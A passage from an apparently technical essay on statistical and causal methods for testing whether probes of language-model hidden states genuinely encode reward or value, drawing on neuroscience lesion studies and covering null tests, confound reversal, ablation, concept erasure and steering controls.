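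Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, responded by reanalysing their own recordings. They first simulated neurons that had no relation to value but whose firing drifted as much as that of the real ones. An ordinary test identified more than 10 per cent of these as action-value neurons, although the expected rate was 5 per cent. Four stricter tests each identified close to 5 per cent. Two of these compared each neuron's firing with values from other sessions or from simulated ones, and two scrambled the firing in a way that preserved its slow rhythms.

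Three of the four tests still found action-value signals in all eight rat brain areas except the dorsolateral striatum. The comparison with other sessions found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues argue that this comparison can be too strict. The better option switched sides after every block of about 40 trials, so values in one session often rose and fell together with those in another, and a neuron that really encodes value would correlate with both.

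The reanalysis makes it unlikely that every action-value signal is an artefact, but it also confirms that the ordinary test produces too many positive results. The two groups mostly disagree about how much of the signal remains. Shin and colleagues recommend measuring any method's false-positive rate on meaningless data that resemble the real data, which is equally good advice for testing a probe.

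### Tokens within one response

Consecutive tokens in a response have similar hidden states, because each state depends on nearly the same text. Expected success also changes gradually as a solution develops. A probe's output can therefore correlate with the success rate only because both change slowly, just as a random neuron's activity can correlate with an action value.

If neighbouring values of one series correlate at a and those of the other at b, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, n tokens are worth roughly

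n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent ones. With a and b both at 0.99, a response of 1,000 tokens is worth about 10. The standard error of a correlation is then about 0.32 instead of 0.03, so a correlation of 0.3 that seems to be nine or ten standard errors from zero is within one.

Answers to the same question aren't independent either. With the success rates of 90 and 10 per cent used earlier, 10,000 answers to 1,000 questions estimate the model's average accuracy only as precisely as about 1,480 independent answers would. The safest way to get a confidence interval is to resample whole questions, keeping all their answers and tokens together.

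The comparison between sessions can also be used here. The researcher can pair the probe's output for one response with the success curve of another response of similar length, repeat this for many pairs, and check whether the output correlates more strongly with the curve from its own response. If success tends to rise towards the end of every response, the mismatched pairs will correlate too. Shin and colleagues saw this as a weakness because it can hide a real signal, but for a reward probe it is partly an advantage, since position in the response is a confound that the test should remove.

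A language model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one separate prompt to the next, so its activity doesn't drift between prompts the way a rat's does between trials. Drift is a problem again when a model plays many rounds within a single context, as Llama did in the task with apples and oranges, or when a researcher tracks a probe's output during training.

### A null that repeats the search

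Researchers usually test probes at every layer and with several token positions, penalties or pruning ratios, then report the best result. With 100 test questions, half of them answered correctly, an uninformative probe has an expected AUROC of 0.50 and a standard error of about 0.06. If the probes were independent, the best of 15 would average about 0.60, and the best of 480 (32 layers × 15 pruning ratios) about 0.68.

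Probes from neighbouring layers or with similar pruning ratios aren't independent, so the real inflation is smaller and hard to calculate. The researcher can measure it by shuffling the labels among the training and test questions, rerunning the entire search over every layer and ratio, and recording the best score. After doing this 999 times, they count how many of the best scores from shuffled labels equal or exceed the real one. If 20 do, the p-value is (20 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.021. Comparing the winning probe with shuffled labels at the winning layer alone would be too lenient, because the real score is the best of 480 attempts and each shuffled score would come from only one.

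Shuffling success labels across all questions breaks their link to question length as well as to the network's activations, so a probe that detects only length would beat this null. Shuffling only among questions of similar length and format preserves the link to length, so a probe that beats this stricter null must detect something else.

The controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* follow the second approach but reuse the penalty chosen for the real probe. That gives the real probe a slight advantage, though probably far too slight to explain leads of more than 0.25.

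An alternative that takes less computation is to choose the layer and settings on one set of questions and score the chosen probe on another. This avoids the inflation altogether, but it leaves less data for each step and works only if the researcher looks at the final set just once.

### The same question, then the reversed confound

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question holds every feature of the question constant, including its difficulty and features that nobody thought to measure. The researcher should calculate the share of pairs that the probe ranks correctly for each question, then average across questions. If the pairs are pooled instead, a question with five right and five wrong answers counts for 25 pairs, while one with a single right answer out of ten counts for only 9. Questions that the model always or never gets right provide no pairs, so the result describes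 only questions of intermediate difficulty. Differences between the answers, such as their length, still need a control.

The final step uses data in which the usual relation between value and the confound is reversed, such as gains described in gloomy language and losses described in cheerful language. Suppose two probes both measure a mixture of value and sentiment, but the first weights them equally and the second gives sentiment twice the weight of value. Value and sentiment correlate at 0.60 in the training data and at −0.60 in the reversed data.

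| Probe | Correlation with value, ordinary data | Correlation with value, reversed data |
|---|---|---|
| Value + sentiment | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Value + 2 × sentiment | 0.81 | −0.12 |

The second probe looks only slightly worse than the first on ordinary data, but it no longer tracks value at all on reversed data. The researcher must not refit the probe on the reversed data or use them to choose a layer, because a refitted probe could learn the new relation. Regressing out the confound beforehand does not replace this test. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* tested four removal procedures and reports mixed results for all of them when the confound changed between data sets.

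### What each pattern of results permits

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| High score with a random split, chance with a split by question | The probe memorised questions |
| No lead over the text-only baseline on new questions | No evidence of information beyond the text |
| Lead over the baseline, but no better than the best of the shuffled searches | Choosing the best layer or setting could explain the lead |
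| Significant across tokens, but not after resampling whole questions | Slow drift could explain the correlation |
| Higher score after matching, but poor results on the discarded cases | Matching removed the hard cases |
| Score well below chance after regressing out the confound | Probably an error in the analysis, not evidence that the signal is absent |
| Positive partial correlation, but a control of low or unknown reliability | No conclusion about an effect independent of the confound |
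| Lead over the baseline, but chance between answers to the same question | The probe reads a property of the question, which may be its difficulty |
| Success within questions, but a score below chance on reversed data | The probe relies mainly on the confound |
| Success on reversed data, but less than on ordinary data | A mixture of value and the confound |
| Equal success on ordinary and reversed data | This confound doesn't explain the score, though another might |

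## Removing and adding the signal to test what it does

A probe that does equally well on ordinary and reversed data has found information about reward in the hidden state, but the model may not use that information. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the hidden state while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its role is the particular job it does. A change in behaviour doesn't establish that role, because many different jobs can lead to the same change. For example, cutting the power to an office stops its accountants from forecasting profits, but the power cable doesn't encode the forecast. Hu and colleagues recommend stating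 in advance what the component supposedly does, then working out which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone.

### What orbitofrontal damage spares

Lesion studies in animals have long relied on such predictions. If the orbitofrontal cortex helps an animal use the current value of a reward, an animal with damage there should still learn which objects hide food. Its only failure should be that it keeps choosing an object after eating its fill of the food underneath.

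*Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task* reports this pattern in monkeys with orbital damage. They learned the objects in 11 sessions on average, against 19 for undamaged monkeys, a difference that chance could explain. They also ate about as much as undamaged monkeys during the devaluation meal, but adjusted their choices less afterwards. Monkeys with damage to the nearby ventrolateral prefrontal cortex adjusted normally but did badly on a task that required following a strategy. *Dorsolateral prefrontal lesions do not impair tests of scene learning and decision-making* found that monkeys with dorsolateral damage also adjusted nearly as well as usual after devaluation. So frontal damage in general can't explain the orbital deficit. But the groups were tiny (three animals had the dorsolateral damage), so these comparisons could detect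 only large differences.

The sparing isn't always complete. In *Neonatal lesions of orbital frontal areas 11/13 in monkeys alter goal-directed behavior*, three of five monkeys with early orbital damage made twice as many errors as the controls while learning 60 pairs of objects, although the groups did not differ significantly. The deficit also depends on the test. In *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, Panayi and Killcross (2018) found that damage in rats disrupted devaluation when a cue predicted the food, but not when the rats had to act to get it. Describing the deficit as an inability to use a changed value is therefore too broad, at least for rats.

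Lesions can also destroy more than the researcher intended. Surgeons who remove tissue probably also cut nerve fibres that only pass through it. *Evidence for Mediodorsal Thalamus and Prefrontal Cortex Interactions during Cognition in Macaques* notes that injecting a neurotoxin into the orbitofrontal cortex causes devaluation deficits similar to those seen after surgical removal. Such toxins mostly spare passing fibres, so cutting those fibres is probably not what causes the deficits.

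### Zeroing the "value neurons"

Xu and colleagues ran the equivalent of a lesion study on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Working on one layer at a time, they zeroed the 1 per cent of hidden-state entries that their value probe weighted most heavily (about 36 of 3,584). The table shows the model's accuracy on MATH500, which was 75.2 per cent before any zeroing.

| Entries set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
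|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 |
| Random entries | 77.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Entries picked by a next-token probe | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 |
| Entries with the largest weights | 74.6 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| Entries picked by Wanda | 74.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 73.4 |

With 500 problems, changes of about 2 points are within noise, so zeroing random entries had no detectable effect. Wanda, a method for shrinking networks, ranks connections by their weights and the size of the activations that pass through them, without using reward labels. Zeroing the entries it selected in layer 3 still lowered the score by 27.0 points. A large drop can therefore occur without a connection to reward.

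In layer 2, the researchers also compared benchmarks and tested four kinds of unusually influential component. The most damaging were "rogue dimensions", a few entries that dominate measures of similarity between hidden states.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with nothing zeroed | With value neurons zeroed | With rogue dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.2 | 37.0 | 65.8 |
| GSM8K | 93.0 | 52.8 | 81.6 |
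| ARC | 82.2 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| PopQA | 42.6 | 46.2 | not reported |
| EntityQuestions | 27.2 | 24.2 | not reported |

Removing any of the other three kinds of neurons lowered scores by at most 2 points on each of the three reasoning benchmarks. Removing the value neurons barely changed scores on PopQA and EntityQuestions, which test factual recall. Xu and colleagues conclude that the value neurons "might" be necessary for reasoning and "might" be specific to reward.

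A further experiment seems weaker. Zeroing the top 20 per cent of value neurons in earlier layers of a larger Qwen model changed where a "dopamine neuron" in layer 5 peaked and dipped. Zeroing a random 20 per cent of entries had much less effect. But if losing 1 per cent can halve a model's accuracy, losing 20 per cent probably disrupts most of what happens in later layers, whether or not it relates to reward.

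### Why lost accuracy doesn't identify value

The results fit a simpler explanation, that these entries support reasoning in general. Performance fell on the three benchmarks that require reasoning but not on the two that require recall. This comparison can't isolate the effect of reward, because a correct answer about a capital city earns the same reward as a correct answer in algebra.

Neurons chosen without reference to reward can produce a similar pattern. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons selected by the kind of task they serve in six models. Removing the formal-reasoning neurons impaired other formal-reasoning tasks by 32.0 per cent, the largest effect within any domain. Removing the language neurons impaired other language tasks by 20.4 per cent and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 per cent. These results only partly match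 Xu and colleagues' entries, because the six-model study found only language neurons in the early layers.

Answer length is another possible explanation. Suppose zeroing gives each token a 0.14 per cent chance of making the answer wrong. About half of all 500-token solutions would be unaffected, which would reduce accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2 to about 37 per cent. A ten-token answer would be unaffected 98.6 per cent of the time, so PopQA would fall only from 42.6 to 42.0. Damage unrelated to reward or reasoning could therefore look specific to reasoning. Testing recall in long answers and arithmetic in very short ones would show whether the damage depends on answer length or on reasoning.

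The comparison with monkeys also suggests that the value neurons don't encode only value. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex could still perform the task and failed only when a reward lost its value. A model that has lost its estimate of success should still do algebra, though it might misjudge which problems to attempt. But with its value neurons in layer 5 zeroed, the model solved only 6 of 500 problems.

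In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small network trained on the video game Pong played expertly with only three active neurons in a key layer. One barely distinguished between moves but correlated at 0.52 with the network's value estimate. Removing it cut the score from 19.4 to 7.4, and the paper calls it a value encoder. But the network has separate outputs for choosing moves and estimating value, and only the first affects play after training. Removing the neuron must therefore have lowered the score by changing the input to the move-choosing output. The neuron may well encode value, but the lower score isn't evidence that it does.

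Sudden damage can also exaggerate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which silencing a brain area disrupted song at once, while permanent damage to it caused only a temporary deficit. Silencing had disturbed other circuits that later adapted. Zeroing entries in a language model is always sudden, because the rest of the model has no time to adapt. A researcher could briefly fine-tune the damaged model on ordinary text, keeping the entries at zero, and see whether its ability to do mathematics recovers.

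### Large activations and unstable probes

Xu and colleagues leave two confounds to future work. One is that the value neurons may overlap with hidden-state entries that have large activations. Suppose an entry is close to 50 on every prompt and varies by only 1 in either direction with the chance of success. Setting it to zero removes this small signal, but it also shifts the hidden state by about 50, a change that never reaches later layers in normal use. Zeroing 36 random entries of typical size 1 shifts the state by only 6, so it isn't a fair control.

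*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied entries in the last layer that take extreme values for most inputs, and found that they push the model towards predicting frequent words. Zeroing such entries could disrupt a model's choice of words without affecting any estimate of reward. In layer 2, Xu and colleagues' controls make large activations an unlikely explanation for the damage from zeroing value neurons, because zeroing "massive activations" there changed MATH500 accuracy by only +0.8 points. They didn't run these controls in layers 3 to 5, where zeroing the value neurons did even more damage.

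Replacing an entry with its average is gentler than zeroing it. In the example, the entry would stay at 50 and lose only the variation that might carry information. However, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that this method gave more variable results than zeroing in reward models, and uses zeroing for its main experiments. A researcher should try both, and match the random control to the size of the shift as well as the number of entries.

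The second confound is probe instability. A probe trained on different rollouts might select different entries, especially if several carry nearly the same information. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined neurons that a sparse probe had selected for predicting false answers. Suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did, over five random seeds. But the probe had picked representatives from clusters of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected on all three question sets. The selected neurons can therefore have a real causal effect without being special. To check this for value neurons, one can train several probes on separate rollouts and zero each probe's selection in turn.

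Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent preregistered replication of their interventions, which they say improved their understanding of the results. They don't report what the replication found, so it can't yet count as evidence for or against those results.

### When adding works and removing doesn't

Steering tests whether the model responds to a change along a direction, and removal tests whether it normally depends on that direction. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on the same direction and got different results.

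The models moved through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried them to a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In half the runs, an announcement three steps earlier told the model where it would land. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for bad outcomes from the average for good ones to get a good–bad direction.

| Intervention in Qwen3-4B | Result |
|---|---|
| Real announcement of a bad outcome | Changed about 41% of actions |
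| Real announcement of a good outcome | Changed about 24% of actions |
| Adding the shift that a bad announcement normally causes along the direction | Changed 3.8% of actions |
| Adding any of eight random vectors of equal length | Changed at most 1% of actions |
| Removing the direction | Difference in actions after good and bad announcements fell from 0.313 to 0.303 |

The model responded to the direction more than to random ones, but its response to real announcements hardly depended on the direction. Removing the direction still changed 8.2 per cent of individual actions, compared with about 0.5 per cent for a random direction. A researcher who counted only changed actions could have wrongly concluded that the model relied on the direction to process good and bad news.

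Reinforcement learning in the maze made the model more dependent on the direction. Removing it from three layers reduced the difference between good and bad announcements by 19 per cent after training, compared with 2 per cent before, though this result comes from a single training run. Even after training, the direction encoded more than the outcome. When two runs ended with the same number of points, its reading still depended on whether the model had received the announcement.

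If removing a signal has no effect, the result is also ambiguous, because the network may have recovered the signal or compensated for its loss. Li and colleagues removed the direction only at the token where the model chose its move, so later layers could have recovered the announcement from earlier tokens. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers silenced a motor area in mice preparing a movement. Activity recovered quickly after they silenced the area on one side of the brain, but it did not recover before the end of the delay after they silenced both sides. Parts of a language model can also compensate for attention components that a researcher has removed.

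### Erasing a confound and refitting the probe

Removal can also test a suspected confound. In concept erasure, the researcher removes information about sentiment or length from the hidden states, fits the reward probe again and checks how much of its score survives. The simplest method projects out one direction. If u is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

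Projecting out a valence axis may remove little of the valence information a classifier can use. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived such an axis in Qwen3-4B from stories about nine emotions. The axis alone separated positive from negative film-review sentences with an AUROC of 0.832. A classifier on the full hidden state scored 0.909, and after they projected out the axis and retrained the classifier, it scored 0.907.

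Removing any of 20 random directions changed the score even less, so the drop of 0.002 is real but too small to matter. Assuming normally distributed scores, the score would have fallen to about 0.82 if the rest of the hidden state had carried only independent information about sentiment. Nearly all the axis's information about sentiment was therefore also available elsewhere in the hidden state. A reward probe that does just as well after a valence axis is projected out may still be relying on sentiment.

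Retraining is essential to this test. When the same researchers removed a valence component from ten networks that recognise emotions from brain recordings, without retraining them, all ten lost accuracy. This shows that the existing classifiers relied on the component, but not that the information was gone.

Whether removing one direction is enough depends on the direction. Radwan and colleagues derived their axis from stories, not from the reviews. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe relies on the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. If researchers project out exactly that difference, a linear probe retrained on the same texts can't learn the property.

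Suppose tone and reward are each +1 or −1 and unrelated, and a hidden state contains two numbers, tone and tone + reward.

| Removed from the hidden state | AUROC for tone after refitting | AUROC for reward after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| The first number | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| The difference between cheerful and gloomy averages | 0.5 | 1 |

Removing the number that seems to encode tone leaves most of the information about tone and makes the reward probe less accurate. The averages differ equally in both numbers, and removing the direction of that difference leaves only information about reward.

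This works because tone and reward are unrelated in the example. In ordinary text, the difference between the average activations for cheerful and gloomy passages also reflects some difference in reward. The researcher should therefore find the tone direction using training texts that pair each tone with each payoff, then erase it from the activations for both training and test texts.

The researcher also has to retrain a sentiment classifier on new texts, where the averages may differ slightly, and remove further directions if it still beats chance. They then have to use a two-layer classifier, which can find nonlinear information that remains when the averages are equal.

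Length needs to be removed in the same way, using the direction along which hidden states vary with length instead of the difference between averages. Once no classifier can recover the confound, researchers can compare the reward probe's score with its score after removing the same number of random directions.

### An intervention that should change only choices

A selective test needs a prediction about behaviour that would be wrong if the signal served reasoning or sentiment. Suppose a model chooses between two symbols worth different numbers of points, and the log-odds of choosing the first are

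k × (points for the first − points for the second)

The constant k measures how strongly payoffs affect choice. With k = 1, the model chooses an option worth 2 points more than the alternative 88 per cent of the time. Removing a value signal should reduce k. If k falls to 0.2, the model chooses the better option only 60 per cent of the time. The model should still be able to report how many points each symbol is worth, since this requires only reading the rules.

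| Measurement after removal | Value signal | General reasoning | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of payoffs on choices | Smaller | Smaller | Unchanged |
| Stating what each option pays | Unchanged | Worse | Unchanged |
| Accuracy on mathematics | Unchanged | Worse | Unchanged |
| Tone of replies | Unchanged | Unpredictable | Changed |
| Length of replies | Unchanged | Probably changed | Roughly unchanged |
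| Token probabilities on unrelated text | Unchanged | Worse | Worse on emotional text |

"Unchanged" should mean within a tolerance the researcher sets beforehand, such as 1 percentage point of accuracy. The value neurons would fail this test because accuracy on mathematics fell by half. Steering with the maze vectors or along the valence-assent axis would also fail, because it changed how models reasoned.

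Adding the signal gives a more precise prediction. The researcher steers the model only while it reads about the first symbol, and stops before it chooses. If this adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing that symbol and k is 1, steering has the same effect as 1.5 extra points, so the model should choose both symbols equally often when the second gives 1.5 points more. A vector that makes the model more likely to choose the first option or a particular answer letter could have the same effect, so the researcher should also test steering while the model reads about the second symbol, and assign the letters at random after the steering ends.

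To test a probe of expected success, the researcher can let the model choose before each problem between a certain 1 point and a bet worth 3 points if it solves the problem. The model should take the bet when its chance of success is above one third. Lowering the signal should make it decline more bets, without making it solve fewer problems when it has to attempt them.

### Controls for steering

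The minimum control is a set of random vectors of the same length as the value vector, with enough of them that the value vector is unlikely to have a bigger effect than all of them by luck. The chance of that is 1 in 9 with eight random vectors and 1 in 20 with 19. Random vectors are still a weak control, because they barely change the activations along the few directions that affect the model most. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, a random vector of length 10 typically has a component of only about 0.17 along any particular direction.

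A sentiment vector of the same length is a harder comparison. If it shifts choices between payoffs as much as the value vector does, the experiment hasn't separated value from sentiment. A vector for some other strong feature, such as formality, would show how much any meaningful change disturbs the model.

Researchers need to test several strengths because large vectors can force almost any behaviour. In Li and colleagues' experiment, adding three times the natural shift changed about 21 per cent of actions and adding six times changed about 50 per cent, while random vectors at the highest strength changed 3 to 4 per cent. Adding the natural shift at its original strength changed 3.8 per cent of actions, and reversing it changed 3.3 per cent. These counts can't show whether the original and reversed shifts had opposite effects, so researchers should record which option each change favoured.

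Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, tested a pleasure-minus-pain vector at 19 strengths in Gemma-2-9B. The model chose a number from 1 to 3 and earned that many points, but some prompts attached pleasure to choosing 2 and others attached pain to choosing 3. In layer 15, strengths between −2 and +2 had essentially no effect. A strength of +200 raised the model's preference for 2 over 3 from about 78 to 90 per cent, and −200 lowered it to about 42. In layer 13, the effect was reversed.

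They also steered along the direction that directly raises the score of "2" relative to "3". The effects were about 40 to 50 times as large, which confirmed that the steering method worked. Removing the valence direction in layer 15 lowered the preference for 2 by only about 2 percentage points. Replacing the whole hidden state in that layer with the average for pleasure prompts or for pain prompts did not change the preference.

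The task also makes the sign hard to interpret. Pleasure attached to 2 and pain attached to 3 are both reasons to choose 2, so adding a signed value vector would not obviously push the choice toward either number. Attaching pleasure and pain to each number equally often would fix this. The main result should then come from adding the vector at its natural strength, which is the size of the shift that a real change in payoff produces at the same layer and token.
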